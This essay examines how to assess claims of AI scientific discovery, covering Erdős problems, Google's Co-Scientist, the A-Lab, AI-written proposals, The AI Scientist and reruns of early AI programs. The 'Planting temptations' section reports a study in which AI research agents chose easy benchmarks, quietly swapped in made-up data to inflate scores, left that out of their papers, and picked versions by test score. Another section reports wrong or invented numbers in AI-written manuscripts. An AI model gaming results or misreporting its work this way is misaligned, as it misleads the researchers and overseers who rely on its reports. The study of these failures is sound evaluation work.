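In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke, then working at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and significant partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, then announced in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers, unknown to Bloom, that solved the problems.

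GPT-5 had pointed to the papers that contained the answers, but Weil announced this successful literature search as ten new proofs. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, unfairly wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own".

People can mistake a known result for a new one even in good faith. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes a case involving Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two AI enthusiasts in their early twenties. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a language model's proof of Problem 333 and wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no model had fully autonomously solved a previously unsolved Erdős problem before. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted that he had made this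 mistake twice and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

### What AI has proved since

By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. This time nobody could find an earlier proof. Barreto checked the logic with another AI tool, Aristotle, but such a check can't show whether a proof is new. Later that month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported solving four more problems and finding forgotten solutions to nine others.

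On 20 May, OpenAI announced a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, a result that changed many mathematicians' minds. The problem is to find how many pairs in a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A large square grid with unit spacing has about two such pairs for every point. Cleverly scaled grids have more, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than those, but OpenAI's model found arrangements that do.

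There is unusually good evidence that this disproof was new. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, so there was no accepted disproof for the model to recall. OpenAI also published nine mathematicians' comments on the proof. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* points out that one of them was Bloom, who had corrected Weil seven months earlier.

The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. The proof combined existing tools, but combining them took a construction that one expert called "intimidating". Bloom and three colleagues then used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. If specialists had already known how to use the tools this way, they would probably have done so sooner.

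On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances, including solutions to three Erdős problems. Weil was wrong about what GPT-5 did in October 2025, but within a year AI systems had solved more than ten Erdős problems that had still been open.

### Tails from other viruses

Biology has no equivalent of Bloom's website, so it is harder to tell whether a biological idea is new. Google's AI co-scientist is a group of agents built on the company's Gemini models. Some agents propose hypotheses and search the literature, while others criticise the proposals, rank them and improve the best ones.

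José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London tested it with a question about capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI makes its own protein shell, but it needs a tail from a phage, or bacterial virus, to inject its DNA into a new cell. A given tail works only on certain bacteria, yet cf-PICIs turn up in several species. The biologists had found that this happens because the shells leave the cell without tails and then pick up tails from phages that infect other species.

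Costa and Penadés had not published their experimental results when they asked Co-Scientist how cf-PICIs could spread between species. After two days, its top hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages. Costa called this hypothesis "a mirror of the experimental results", and Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer.

Co-Scientist had a large part of the answer, although Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) concludes that it "could have known nothing" of the team's results, which the team had withheld because of a pending patent. New Scientist reported, in a passage quoted in a discussion of Slashdot's *Google's AI 'Co-Scientist' Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days* (2025), that the system's input included the team's own 2023 paper, which described how these elements steal phage tails. At that time the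 biologists thought the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. Penadés said that all the pieces were already in print, in different places, and that the system had put them together.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes the input as "only minimal background information". The input may have been short, but one paper can contain most of an answer. The remaining step was to drop the restriction to a single cell. Co-Scientist may have inferred that the restriction was unnecessary, or it may have overlooked it. Running the system many times, with and without the 2023 paper, would help show how much of the hypothesis came from that paper.

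The biologists also knew that their question had a good answer. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* says they had been thinking about the topic for over ten years and chose it because they had already done the experiments. Comparing those years with the two days Co-Scientist took is misleading, because the biologists spent much of their time showing that the hypothesis was true.

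Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, assessed the system's five highest-ranked hypotheses and reported that some had opened new lines of research in their laboratories. They called AI a potential "creative engine". The university later announced the work in *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*, saying that AI could accelerate human insight without replacing it. The other hypotheses may eventually be better evidence of originality than the famous match, because the biologists did not already have the answers.

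Gottweis, Weng and colleagues also tested Co-Scientist's suggestions for treating acute myeloid leukaemia with existing drugs. They call one candidate, KIRA6, "completely novel". Co-Scientist's own review rated the idea's novelty as moderate. That is the better description because, according to the review, other researchers had already studied the protein KIRA6 blocks as a target in this leukaemia, though not with this drug.

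### New to science or new to the platform?

The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic materials. Its robots mix and heat powders, then measure how the product scatters X-rays. Software compares the pattern with the one expected for the target material and changes the recipe if the synthesis has failed. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

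In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined all of these and two more that the A-Lab had made with human help. They concluded that none of the 43 was new. The software had misidentified most of them, and the rest were already known when the A-Lab's paper came out, though three of those had entered the literature only after the database snapshot used for the predictions.

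The main problem was disorder. In a crystal that mixes sodium chloride with potassium chloride, for example, sodium and potassium atoms share the same set of positions at random. An ordered crystal with the same composition would give each element its own positions, and chemists could reasonably call it a different material. Order can produce extra peaks in the X-ray pattern, but if the two elements have similar numbers of electrons, the ordered and disordered patterns may be impossible to tell apart. Leeman and colleagues thought that about two thirds of the A-Lab's claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that were already known, rather than the ordered versions it was meant to make.

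The A-Lab chose its targets from the Materials Project, a database that contains no disordered compounds. An ordered version of a known disordered material could therefore look like a discovery, because the database could not represent the original. Adam made a similar mistake with the gene BCY1, for which the correct explanation may have been one that its model of yeast could not express. Leeman and colleagues argued that anyone claiming a new material must also test whether known ones explain the data equally well.

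Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded in *Author Correction* (2026) that by "novel" they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". Lenat had made the same distinction in his thesis when he called concepts new to AM, but the A-Lab's readers waited about two years for it. The corrected paper's title refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

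The A-Lab team also removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They rechecked the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and finding the evidence for 4 inconclusive. This doesn't mean that Leeman and colleagues were wrong about most of the identifications, because the revised count of 36 out of 57 treats partly disordered versions of a target as successes, as Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. The A-Lab is still impressive at making materials, but its first campaign is not good evidence that it can discover them.

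Di Gianluca and colleagues used a stricter standard in their own test of 34 predicted compounds from public databases. They counted a compound as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three compounds passed. Another formed a new structure, though not the predicted one, and a 1974 paper had already listed its composition. Ten targets formed disordered versions of the predicted structures.

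The researchers found that another three compounds were already known when they searched the literature more thoroughly. One, a compound of yttrium, tin and copper, was in the standard catalogue of crystal structures, but the Materials Project had labelled it "theoretical", the label the A-Lab team had used to choose its targets.

### Thirteen experts look for copying

Most AI-written research proposals never reach a laboratory, so readers have to judge their novelty. In one study, experts rated a language model's proposals as more novel than those written by people. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, later suspected that those experts had missed copying because nobody had asked them to look for it.

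They recruited 13 experts in language processing and gave them 50 AI-written documents. Of these, 36 were new proposals on the experts' own topics, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet using the earlier study's method. The other 14 were showcase examples, four from that study and ten from a system called The AI Scientist. The experts searched for earlier work and scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a direct copy of a published method). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit.

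Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the authors of the suspected sources, and lowered scores when those authors disagreed. They counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism:

| Score | Documents | Confirmed by the source's authors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 (18%) | 7 (14%) |
| 4 | 9 (18%) | 5 (10%) |
| Total | 18 (36%) | 12 (24%) |

Only two of the 50 documents scored 1. Five of the 14 showcase examples had confirmed scores of 4 or 5. One of these five proposed a "resonance graph", which matched what a published paper had called a weighted adjacency matrix, and the rest of the method matched the paper's step by step.

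Software was much worse at finding sources. The method that produced the proposals included a check against published papers, which typically rejected about 1 percent of the proposals. Gupta and Pruthi also had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Language models recognised the match about 89 percent of the time when they were given a proposal and its source together. When they had to find the source through a literature search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 51.3 percent of cases and GPT-4o in 68.5 percent. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, did not find the source of any of the 36 proposals it was given.

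The study has no human comparison group. If experts searched as hard for the sources of 50 proposals by doctoral students, they would find some overlap there too, and nobody knows how much. Asking people to presume plagiarism also encourages them to see it. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the source lowered the score by at least two points. The word "plagiarism" implies copying, but a close match could be an independent reinvention, as AM's highly divisible numbers were. Copying is more likely here, because the model had learned from a huge body of text and began each topic by retrieving related papers.

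The 24 percent figure covers only 2024 models in one field, so it is a poor guide to how often current systems copy. The finding about readers is more likely to remain true. Experts judging whether an idea seems novel can miss a source they would find if they searched for it.

### Tests that can show newness

One test is whether a result was published after the model's training data ends, since the model can't have learned it from a later paper. Gupta and Pruthi used the cutoff the other way, counting a match only if the source was available by April 2024, the cutoff for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so that the model could have seen it. But a cutoff doesn't rule out later sources if the system can search the web, as Co-Scientist does. Results also circulate in talks, theses and preprints before publication, and an older paper may contain most of the answer.

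Researchers can instead set problems whose solutions they have not published, as the biologists did with Co-Scientist and mathematicians did in a test called First Proof. This rules out simple copying only while the solutions stay private, so each problem stops being useful once its solution becomes public. Privacy is harder to guarantee when researchers use AI tools for their own work, as the dispute over Anthropic's CRISPR-like system showed. The wording of a question can also give away part of the answer, and an unpublished result may be only a short step from a published one, as the 2023 paper on phage tails shows.

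Expert searches for earlier work are the most direct check, especially if the experts expect to find something and ask whoever wrote a possible source to confirm the match. A search can show that a result is old but never that it is new. Problem 728 counts as new because many motivated people looked for an earlier proof and failed to find one. Few results in chemistry or biology attract that much attention. Searches also miss work that is in other languages, under other names or behind paywalls, and Gottweis, Weng and colleagues list missing paywalled work as a weakness of Co-Scientist's own searches.

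The remaining test is to have the system predict the outcome of an experiment that nobody has done. No training text can contain the measurement, so a surprising prediction that comes true is hard to explain as recall. The idea behind the prediction may still be old, since many published hypotheses have never been tested. Experiments are also slow, and people can misread their results. For example, chemists disagreed about the identity of the powders that the A-Lab's robots made.

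## How many failures stand behind each reported success?

A result can be correct and new but still give a misleading impression of the system that produced it. Suppose a system succeeds once in 50 tries. Over 200 tries, it will produce about four successes. A system that succeeds half the time would need only about eight tries for the same number, and a reader who sees only the successes can't tell the two systems apart. Even the weaker system is nearly certain to succeed at least once in 200 tries, since its chance of failing every time is less than 2 percent.

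The number of attempts matters less to someone who only wants to know whether one result is true. If a proof checker accepts a proof, 199 failed attempts don't weaken it. But the number does affect how far a result can be trusted when luck can pass for success. If 20 methods guess at random on a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, they will average about 50 correct answers, but the best of them will typically get about 59. Someone who saw only that score might think the method had learned something.

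Lenat published what was perhaps AM's best run without saying how many complete runs there had been. His successors can produce far more attempts to choose from.

### How one AI-written paper passed review

The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana, proposes ideas for machine-learning research, runs the experiments and writes the papers. *The AI Scientist* (2024) presents the original version and includes an appendix of "highlighted" papers. People had to supply that version with starting code for each topic. A 2025 version wrote its own code, and one of its papers passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

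In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) report that they gave the system the workshop's theme of negative and unexpected results, and it proposed about 20 ideas. They then changed the prompt to ask for practical applications and got about 20 more.

| Stage | Number | Who chose |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas proposed | About 40 | The system |
| Ideas pursued | 3 | People |
| Complete manuscripts | Several for each idea | The system wrote one per run |
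| Manuscripts submitted | 3, the best for each idea | People |
| Manuscripts good enough to accept | 1 | Workshop reviewers |

The successful paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in roughly the top 45 percent of 43 submissions. The team withdrew it after the review, as they had agreed with the organisers beforehand.

The success rate of one in three therefore applies only to manuscripts that people had already picked as the best. Nobody knows the rate for everything the system wrote, because the workshop's reviewers never saw the rest. Yamada and colleagues said openly that they wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one paper that survived review, "and not what fraction of the time it can do so".

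Even for the selected manuscripts, one acceptance is weak evidence of ability. The workshop accepted about 70 percent of submissions, so three typical papers would have earned about two acceptances. Three papers with only a 20 percent chance each would still have had a nearly 50 percent chance of at least one acceptance.

When the team later published the work in *Nature*, they wrote that they "manually filtered the most promising outputs at each stage" (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*). They argue that without this filtering the same papers would still have existed, along with others, at a greater total cost. That is a good defence of the claim that the system wrote the paper, since nobody edited its code or text. But the people filtering also did some of the scientific work, because one criterion was whether the code correctly implemented the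 idea, and incorrect implementations were among the system's common failures. Anyone who used the system without that filter would have to deal with those failures.

The accepted paper also had problems that its reviewers missed. It reported that a technique meant to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts had not worked. When Yamada and colleagues examined the code, they found that about 57 percent of the data overlapped between training and testing. The test therefore partly measured memorization and could have missed a real benefit from the technique.

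The *Nature* paper has better evidence about ability than the workshop result. Lu and colleagues used an automated reviewer to score papers written with different language models, and the average score rose as the models improved. An average includes the bad papers that a best example leaves out. But the reviewer was lenient. When tested on conference papers from 2025, it accepted about half of those the conference had rejected. The upward trend is therefore more convincing than the scores.

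Sakana AI announced the workshop paper as the first fully AI-generated one "to pass a rigorous human peer-review process". The abstract in *Nature* is more informative because it gives the workshop's 70 percent acceptance rate.

### Twelve ideas, seven papers

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025), an independent study, gives a less flattering picture of the 2024 version because it reports everything the system produced in one project. The researchers asked the AI Scientist for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. They gave it two example ideas, and it added ten.

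The system rated all 12 ideas as novel. One was micro-batching, a well-known technique for training models on small groups of examples. Another was e-fold cross-validation, a recent model-testing method that Beel and colleagues had supplied themselves. The database the system searched contained papers on the method under that exact name. Beel and colleagues blamed the novelty check's reliance on keyword matching, which is a poor substitute for reading and comparing papers.

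Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and all five were among the system's own ten ideas. The other seven led to manuscripts, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. In the e-fold experiment, the system was supposed to try several values of a setting but left it at 2. It also did not rerun the standard method for comparison, which made the new method look better than it was.

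The system's automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts, but it also rejected nine of ten papers written by people, including four that human reviewers had accepted. Its recommendations are therefore much weaker evidence against the manuscripts than the errors Beel and colleagues found. At most three of the 12 ideas led to a paper without wrong numbers, and the researchers expected reputable conferences and journals to reject even those.

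They tested one topic with one small dataset and a language model from May 2024, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current systems. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google system beat the best human result on 86 of 107 research problems. Because the paper gives the total, readers can see that the system fell short on 21.

### Planting temptations

A count of finished papers misses any selection that happens inside the system. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested for such selection in the 2025 AI Scientist and another system, Agent Laboratory. They invented a puzzle that could not have appeared in either system's training data. Each item was a row of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule accepted or rejected. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to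 develop programs that could learn the rule from examples.

Luo and colleagues first tested whether AI research systems would choose easy tests. They prepared 20 sets of puzzles with meaningless names and listed a previous best score for each, which was higher for the easier sets. They then asked each system to choose four. The AI Scientist made 47 percent of its choices from the easiest group when the scores were listed, and 18 percent when they were not. Agent Laboratory usually chose the first four sets on the list, whatever they were.

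The researchers tested for data leakage, the use of test answers during training, by making 20 or 30 percent of the test answers wrong. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should then have scored only about 80 or 70 percent. The AI Scientist reported at least 97 percent in four of its 20 runs. It had replaced the data with a smaller sample or with examples it had made up, rather than using the test answers. Agent Laboratory also changed the data in two of its 20 runs. Some of the resulting papers did not mention the change, so a reader would have accepted the scores as genuine.

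Luo and colleagues also gave Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist two equally reasonable accuracy measures, then planted errors that lowered one more than the other. They found no evidence that either system deliberately reported the measure with the higher score. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions mentioned first, while the AI Scientist sometimes substituted its own.

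The last experiment produced the most worrying result. Machine-learning researchers normally train on one set of data, choose between versions using another (the validation set), and run a single final test on a third. Luo and colleagues took five versions of a project, ranked from best to worst on all three, and reversed the final test scores, so that the version with the best training and validation results now had the worst test score. A system that followed normal practice would have ignored the change.

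| Version chosen | AI Scientist, original scores | AI Scientist, reversed scores | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 82% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 0% | 49% | 1% | 10% |

Both systems were therefore choosing partly by test score, which can make a lucky result look like skill. The user might honestly report every finished paper without knowing about the versions the system had discarded. The experiment doesn't show how much this inflates ordinary results, because the three sets of scores usually agree more closely than they did after the reversal.

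Luo and colleagues then asked another language model to look for these faults. For each fault, they gave it 200 projects, half of which had the fault. They had planted some of the faults by hand because the systems rarely or never produced them.

| Fault | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code too |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of tests | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80% |
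| Misleading measures | 49% | 73.5% |
| Selection after seeing test scores | 53.5% | 70% |
| Overall | 51% | 74% |

Given only the paper, the model did about as well as chance. An expert might do better, but even an expert can't find a discarded experiment that the paper doesn't mention.

The logs and code helped a great deal, but the model still missed 22 percent of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 papers were faulty, it would correctly flag about 78 and wrongly flag 270. Such a tool can help a person decide where to look, but its warnings aren't enough to reject a paper.

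### What happened to 700 Erdős problems

Google DeepMind's screening of Erdős problems is a good example of how to report failures. In December 2025 the team ran its mathematics system, Aletheia, on all 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's website. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report how many answers survived each stage:

| Stage | Number | Share of all problems |
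|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Answers Aletheia's own checker thought might be correct | 212 | 30% |
| Answers people could clearly grade | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new answers | 5 | 0.7% |

Most surprisingly, only 13 of the 63 valid answers solved the problem Erdős had meant. The other 50 solved a different version, often a trivial one. Sometimes the published wording was faulty, but more often Aletheia had used a different definition of a technical term.

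The number of apparently new answers fell from a high of nine to five as the team searched the literature and consulted outside experts. Two of the five solved a whole problem, and three solved one part of a problem. The team thought none was substantial enough for a research paper by itself. Another account of the project counts four new solutions and nine old ones, so the total of 13 is more certain than the split between new and old.

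Readers can use these figures to calculate the success rate that matters to them. For a mathematician deciding whether to read Aletheia's promising answers, the rate is 6.5 percent, since 13 of the 200 gradable ones were useful. Someone comparing systems might prefer 13 out of 700, though that could underestimate how many problems Aletheia solved, because its checker may have rejected some correct answers among the 488 that people did not grade.

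Feng and colleagues emphasised the failures on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao. They point out that claims about AI accelerating science often cite only the tasks it completed quickly. Such claims omit the time people spend checking wrong answers and searching for earlier versions of correct ones.

Fixing the list of problems and the budget before the runs is even better. Adamczewski and Bloom did this in *FrontierMath Erdős* with 68 problems that were open in August 2026, which Bloom had selected for their interest and difficulty. Each AI model had 300 dollars per problem and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent), which is impressive for open problems. Like Schaffer, who froze BACON's settings before collecting his last 100 cases, Adamczewski and Bloom made it hard to choose a flattering set of problems afterwards.

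### Thirty-five working proteins out of 322

Failures are also easy to count when a laboratory tests a batch of designs. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that the company's models could design proteins using reasoning and code, and reported evidence of binding to five targets. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the laboratory tested 322 small proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs, and 35 of them, or 10.9 percent, bound their targets.

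Each target had at least one success. If OpenAI had shown only one working protein per target, readers could not have told this result apart from one with 5 successes in 322, a rate of 1.6 percent.

GPT-6.2 designed three-dimensional protein shapes, then specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose the 322 candidates to test. The 10.9 percent success rate therefore applies to the whole process, and GPT-6.2's unfiltered designs might have done worse. 凤凰网 cites a rate of 19 percent from the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, but the two rates are only roughly comparable unless the experiments used equally difficult targets and similar laboratory tests.

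The success rate was much higher when the task was to redesign parts of existing antibodies. In one experiment, 128 of 182 new sequences bound their targets (70 percent), and in another, 179 of 272 did (66 percent). Reporting the three experiments separately is much more useful than giving their combined success rate of 44 percent, which is accurate but hides how much harder it was to design a binding protein from scratch.

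### Don't human scientists do this too?

Few human scientists report every failed experiment, and journals tend to prefer positive results, so it would be unfair to reject a sound AI result because the system's developers had not listed every failure. But developers who also say their system can do research reliably are making a claim about its success rate, and they should report the number of attempts.

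Readers can usually guess roughly how many failures are behind a person's work. A doctoral student, for example, has time for only a few serious projects a year. But Beel and colleagues paid only about 6 dollars in model fees for each manuscript. At that price, 200 manuscripts would cost about 1,200 dollars, and a reader who saw only the best four would have no way of knowing about the others.

Large numbers of failed attempts cause the least trouble where checking is quick and inexpensive. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics and program search, where a computer can often check a candidate immediately at negligible cost, with biomedical science, where tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative. A mathematical system can fail thousands of times without wasting anybody's time if a proof checker rejects the failures. In biology,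 somebody has to decide which few ideas are worth testing, and a lucky measurement can make a bad idea look good. How convincing a success is depends on how many ideas were considered, how many were tested and how those were chosen.

Human scientists can't remember every idea they dropped, but AI developers can have software automatically record each run, with its prompts, code and results. Beel and colleagues recommended publishing these logs with AI-generated research, including those from abandoned runs.

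## Can anyone else rerun the work?

A complete log shows what a system did, but not whether it would do the same again. Other researchers can test a reported discovery by checking the result, rerunning the system that produced it, or rebuilding that system from its published description. Checking AM's highly divisible numbers means confirming, for example, that 12 has more divisors than any smaller number, which takes a minute and doesn't require AM. Rerunning AM means running its original code with the same starting concepts. Rebuilding it means writing a new program from Lenat's thesis and seeing whether the new program reaches the same idea.

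A claim can pass one of these tests and fail another. A rerun can succeed where a rebuild from the description fails, because the original code contains whatever the description left out. But a rerun also repeats any mistakes in the code, and only a check of the results will catch them.

### The lost code of AM and EURISKO

Lenat's thesis made AM easy to copy for anyone with access to the right Stanford computer. It named the directory that held the program and added, "if you want to steal AM, take all four files!" Lenat kept EURISKO's code private. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* (White_Flame) reports that when people asked him in later decades, he said he had not kept a copy of either program. Stanford's library has a printout of AM's code, *AM coding in Interlisp* (Lenat, 1975), but it dates from December 1975, before Lenat finished the thesis.

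For decades, then, rebuilding was the main option. Haase built a prototype from Lenat's descriptions, but it duplicated only about half of AM's reported performance, and it is hard to know why. The thesis may have omitted important details, and Ritchie and Hanna had already found it unclear in several places. Haase may also have built some parts differently, or AM may have needed more help from its user than the thesis suggests. Comparing the prototype with the original code would help separate these explanations.

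In November 2023, a few months after Lenat died, the programmer who goes by White_Flame reread the passage about stealing AM. "AM" is too common a word to search for, so White_Flame searched for the names of the four files instead and found them in SAILDART, a digital archive of 229 backup tapes from Stanford's AI laboratory. Lenat's files there had been password-protected during his lifetime. The files included AM, EURISKO and material on Traveller, the game played in the fleet tournaments.

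White_Flame's public copy of AM, *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977* (white-flame), combines files of different ages. One file, which probably holds the concepts judging by its name, is much newer than the others, and someone split another in two after the thesis. The archive also has older versions that may be closer to the AM of 1976. The notes with the copy include no report of anyone running it.

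Even with the right files, a new run might take a different path, because a modern computer would find far more examples within each task's time limit. To repeat the published run, someone would have to shorten the limits to match the old machine, restrict the memory, and enter the user's algorithms and names at the right tasks. Leaving out the user's input would show whether AM needed it.

### What the new EURISKO runs have reproduced

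White_Flame reports that another programmer, seveno4, ran EURISKO on Medley Interlisp "with almost no changes". Medley is the last version of the Lisp dialect that Lenat used, and other people had already spent years reviving it. *The Medley Interlisp Project*, by Young, Masinter and colleagues, describes how a group that included some of the original developers began in 2020 with fragments from at least three sources and took a year to produce a working version.

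The *2024 Medley Interlisp Annual Report* confirms that EURISKO runs on Medley. The public copy of Lenat's source code comes with instructions for compiling the program, starting it and choosing how much it prints. Neither the report nor the instructions give any results, and the *2025 Medley Interlisp Annual Report* does not mention EURISKO.

So far, the runs have shown that the recovered code is complete enough to load and start. None of these accounts reports that EURISKO has rediscovered a concept, produced a useful heuristic or designed a fleet. In *eurisko lives*, a Traveller forum thread from about 2024, a player wrote that the people working on the code had promised to release the Traveller material later.

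Reproducing the tournament fleet would require the program, Lenat's description of the game, the battle simulator and the starting fleet. A run without his morning edits would test EURISKO alone, and Lenat never reported such a test. If the run produced a large fleet of small, heavily armoured ships, that would be better evidence for the program than the 1981 win. If it didn't, the reason might be the missing edits or just different random changes, so the run would need to be repeated, which a modern computer should be able to do many times.

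The recovered files might also be useful without a new run. If they include the final design rules with their MyCreator slots, someone could count how many EURISKO created, a figure Lenat never published.

The listing of Lenat's fleet is public, so anyone with the 1981 rules can simulate battles between it and a conventional fleet. The results could confirm that the design was strong, but not who came up with it.

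### Reviving the Logic Theorist

The best recent example of rerunning an early program involves the Logic Theorist, which predates all of Lenat's programs. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw created it in 1955 and 1956, and some people regard it as the first AI program. It looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's work on logic. In 1957 its creators reported that it had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter.

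*Executable Archaeology* (Shrager, 2026) describes reviving a version of the Logic Theorist that Einar Stefferud published in 1963 to teach programming. Shrager and his helpers copied the code from Stefferud's report, and Shrager wrote software to run IPL-V, the obsolete language it used. In March 2026 he reported that the program had proved 16 of the 23 theorems it tried.

The language's manual was well written, but it was not enough to get this far. At one stage the program didn't stop after finding a proof. Claude, which Shrager was using to help debug, traced the fault to an operation that copies lists, but his version of the operation seemed to match the manual. The Computer History Museum had a deck of punched cards from 1962 with the original code for such operations. That code differed from Shrager's in the way he had suspected, and changing one line fixed the problem.

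A longer paper, *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026), followed in November. It reports that Moews wrote a second program to run IPL-V and gave it Stefferud's own examples. After he worked around a bug in the 1963 code, the rerun succeeded, with output almost identical to what Stefferud had printed, apart from the measures of effort and some memory addresses.

However, some of the proofs were invalid. One of the program's methods, chaining, concludes "*q* implies *s*" from "*q* implies *r*" and "*r* implies *s*". Stefferud's code took the same step whatever connective joined *q* and *r*. The step is valid for "or", since "*q* or *s*" follows from "*q* or *r*" and "*r* implies *s*", but it is invalid for "if and only if".

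The longer of the two proofs that Shrager printed in March contains this mistake. It starts from "P if and only if P" and "P implies (P or P)", and concludes "P if and only if (P or P)". The conclusion is true, but the same reasoning would turn "P implies (P or Q)" into "P if and only if (P or Q)", which is false when P is false and Q is true. Shrager had also described his results as consistent with the original program's behaviour, but they included a proof of theorem 2.13, which Newell, Shaw and Simon had said the program could not prove. Moews and Shrager trace that proof to the same faulty rule, an error from 1963 that the revived program had reproduced.

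Moews also revived the earliest version, from 1956, which had probably never run on a computer. Simon had tested it by having his wife, his children and some graduate students act out its parts. The published listing used some operations without defining them. One routine could run forever, because it could try to replace a variable with an expression that contained the same variable. Replacing *p* with "not *p*", for example, leaves another *p* to replace. The program could detect that a proof existed but had no way to print it. Moews filled the gaps, prevented the endless loop, rewrote parts of the chaining method and added code to print proofs, so his version is partly a rebuild of the original.

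| Version | What ran | Theorems proved, out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Published listing, repaired by Moews | 40 |
| 1957 | Original program, as its creators reported | 38 |
| 1963 | Published listing, with some bugs fixed | 33, plus 2 doubtful |

The totals are close, which makes the 1957 report more believable, but nobody has rerun the program behind it. Shrager did not have that code, and its creators do not seem to have stated the limits they set on time and memory. Programs with similar totals can also prove different theorems. The 1957 program proved theorem 2.17, for instance, but the repaired 1956 version did not.

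The Logic Theorist's most celebrated achievement was a proof of theorem 2.85 shorter than the one in *Principia*. Neither paper reports rerunning the program on that theorem. Any logician can check the proof, but the claim that the program found it depends on its creators' records.

### Thirty AI papers, forty hours each

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, a paper for the 2025 AAAI conference, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tried to reproduce more recent research. They started with 30 of the most cited AI studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016, but rejected eight because they could not get the data or hardware. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the others and did not contact the original researchers.

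| What the researchers had shared | Studies attempted | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed or no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

Counting partial successes, the replicators reproduced 86 percent of the studies with code and data and 33 percent of those with data alone. These rates use generous definitions. A study counted as fully reproduced if every experiment they completed agreed with the original, even if they completed only a few. One partial success had 68 experiments, of which about one matched and seven did not. Counting only full reproductions, the gap is even wider: five of the seven studies with code and data, against one of the 15 with data alone.

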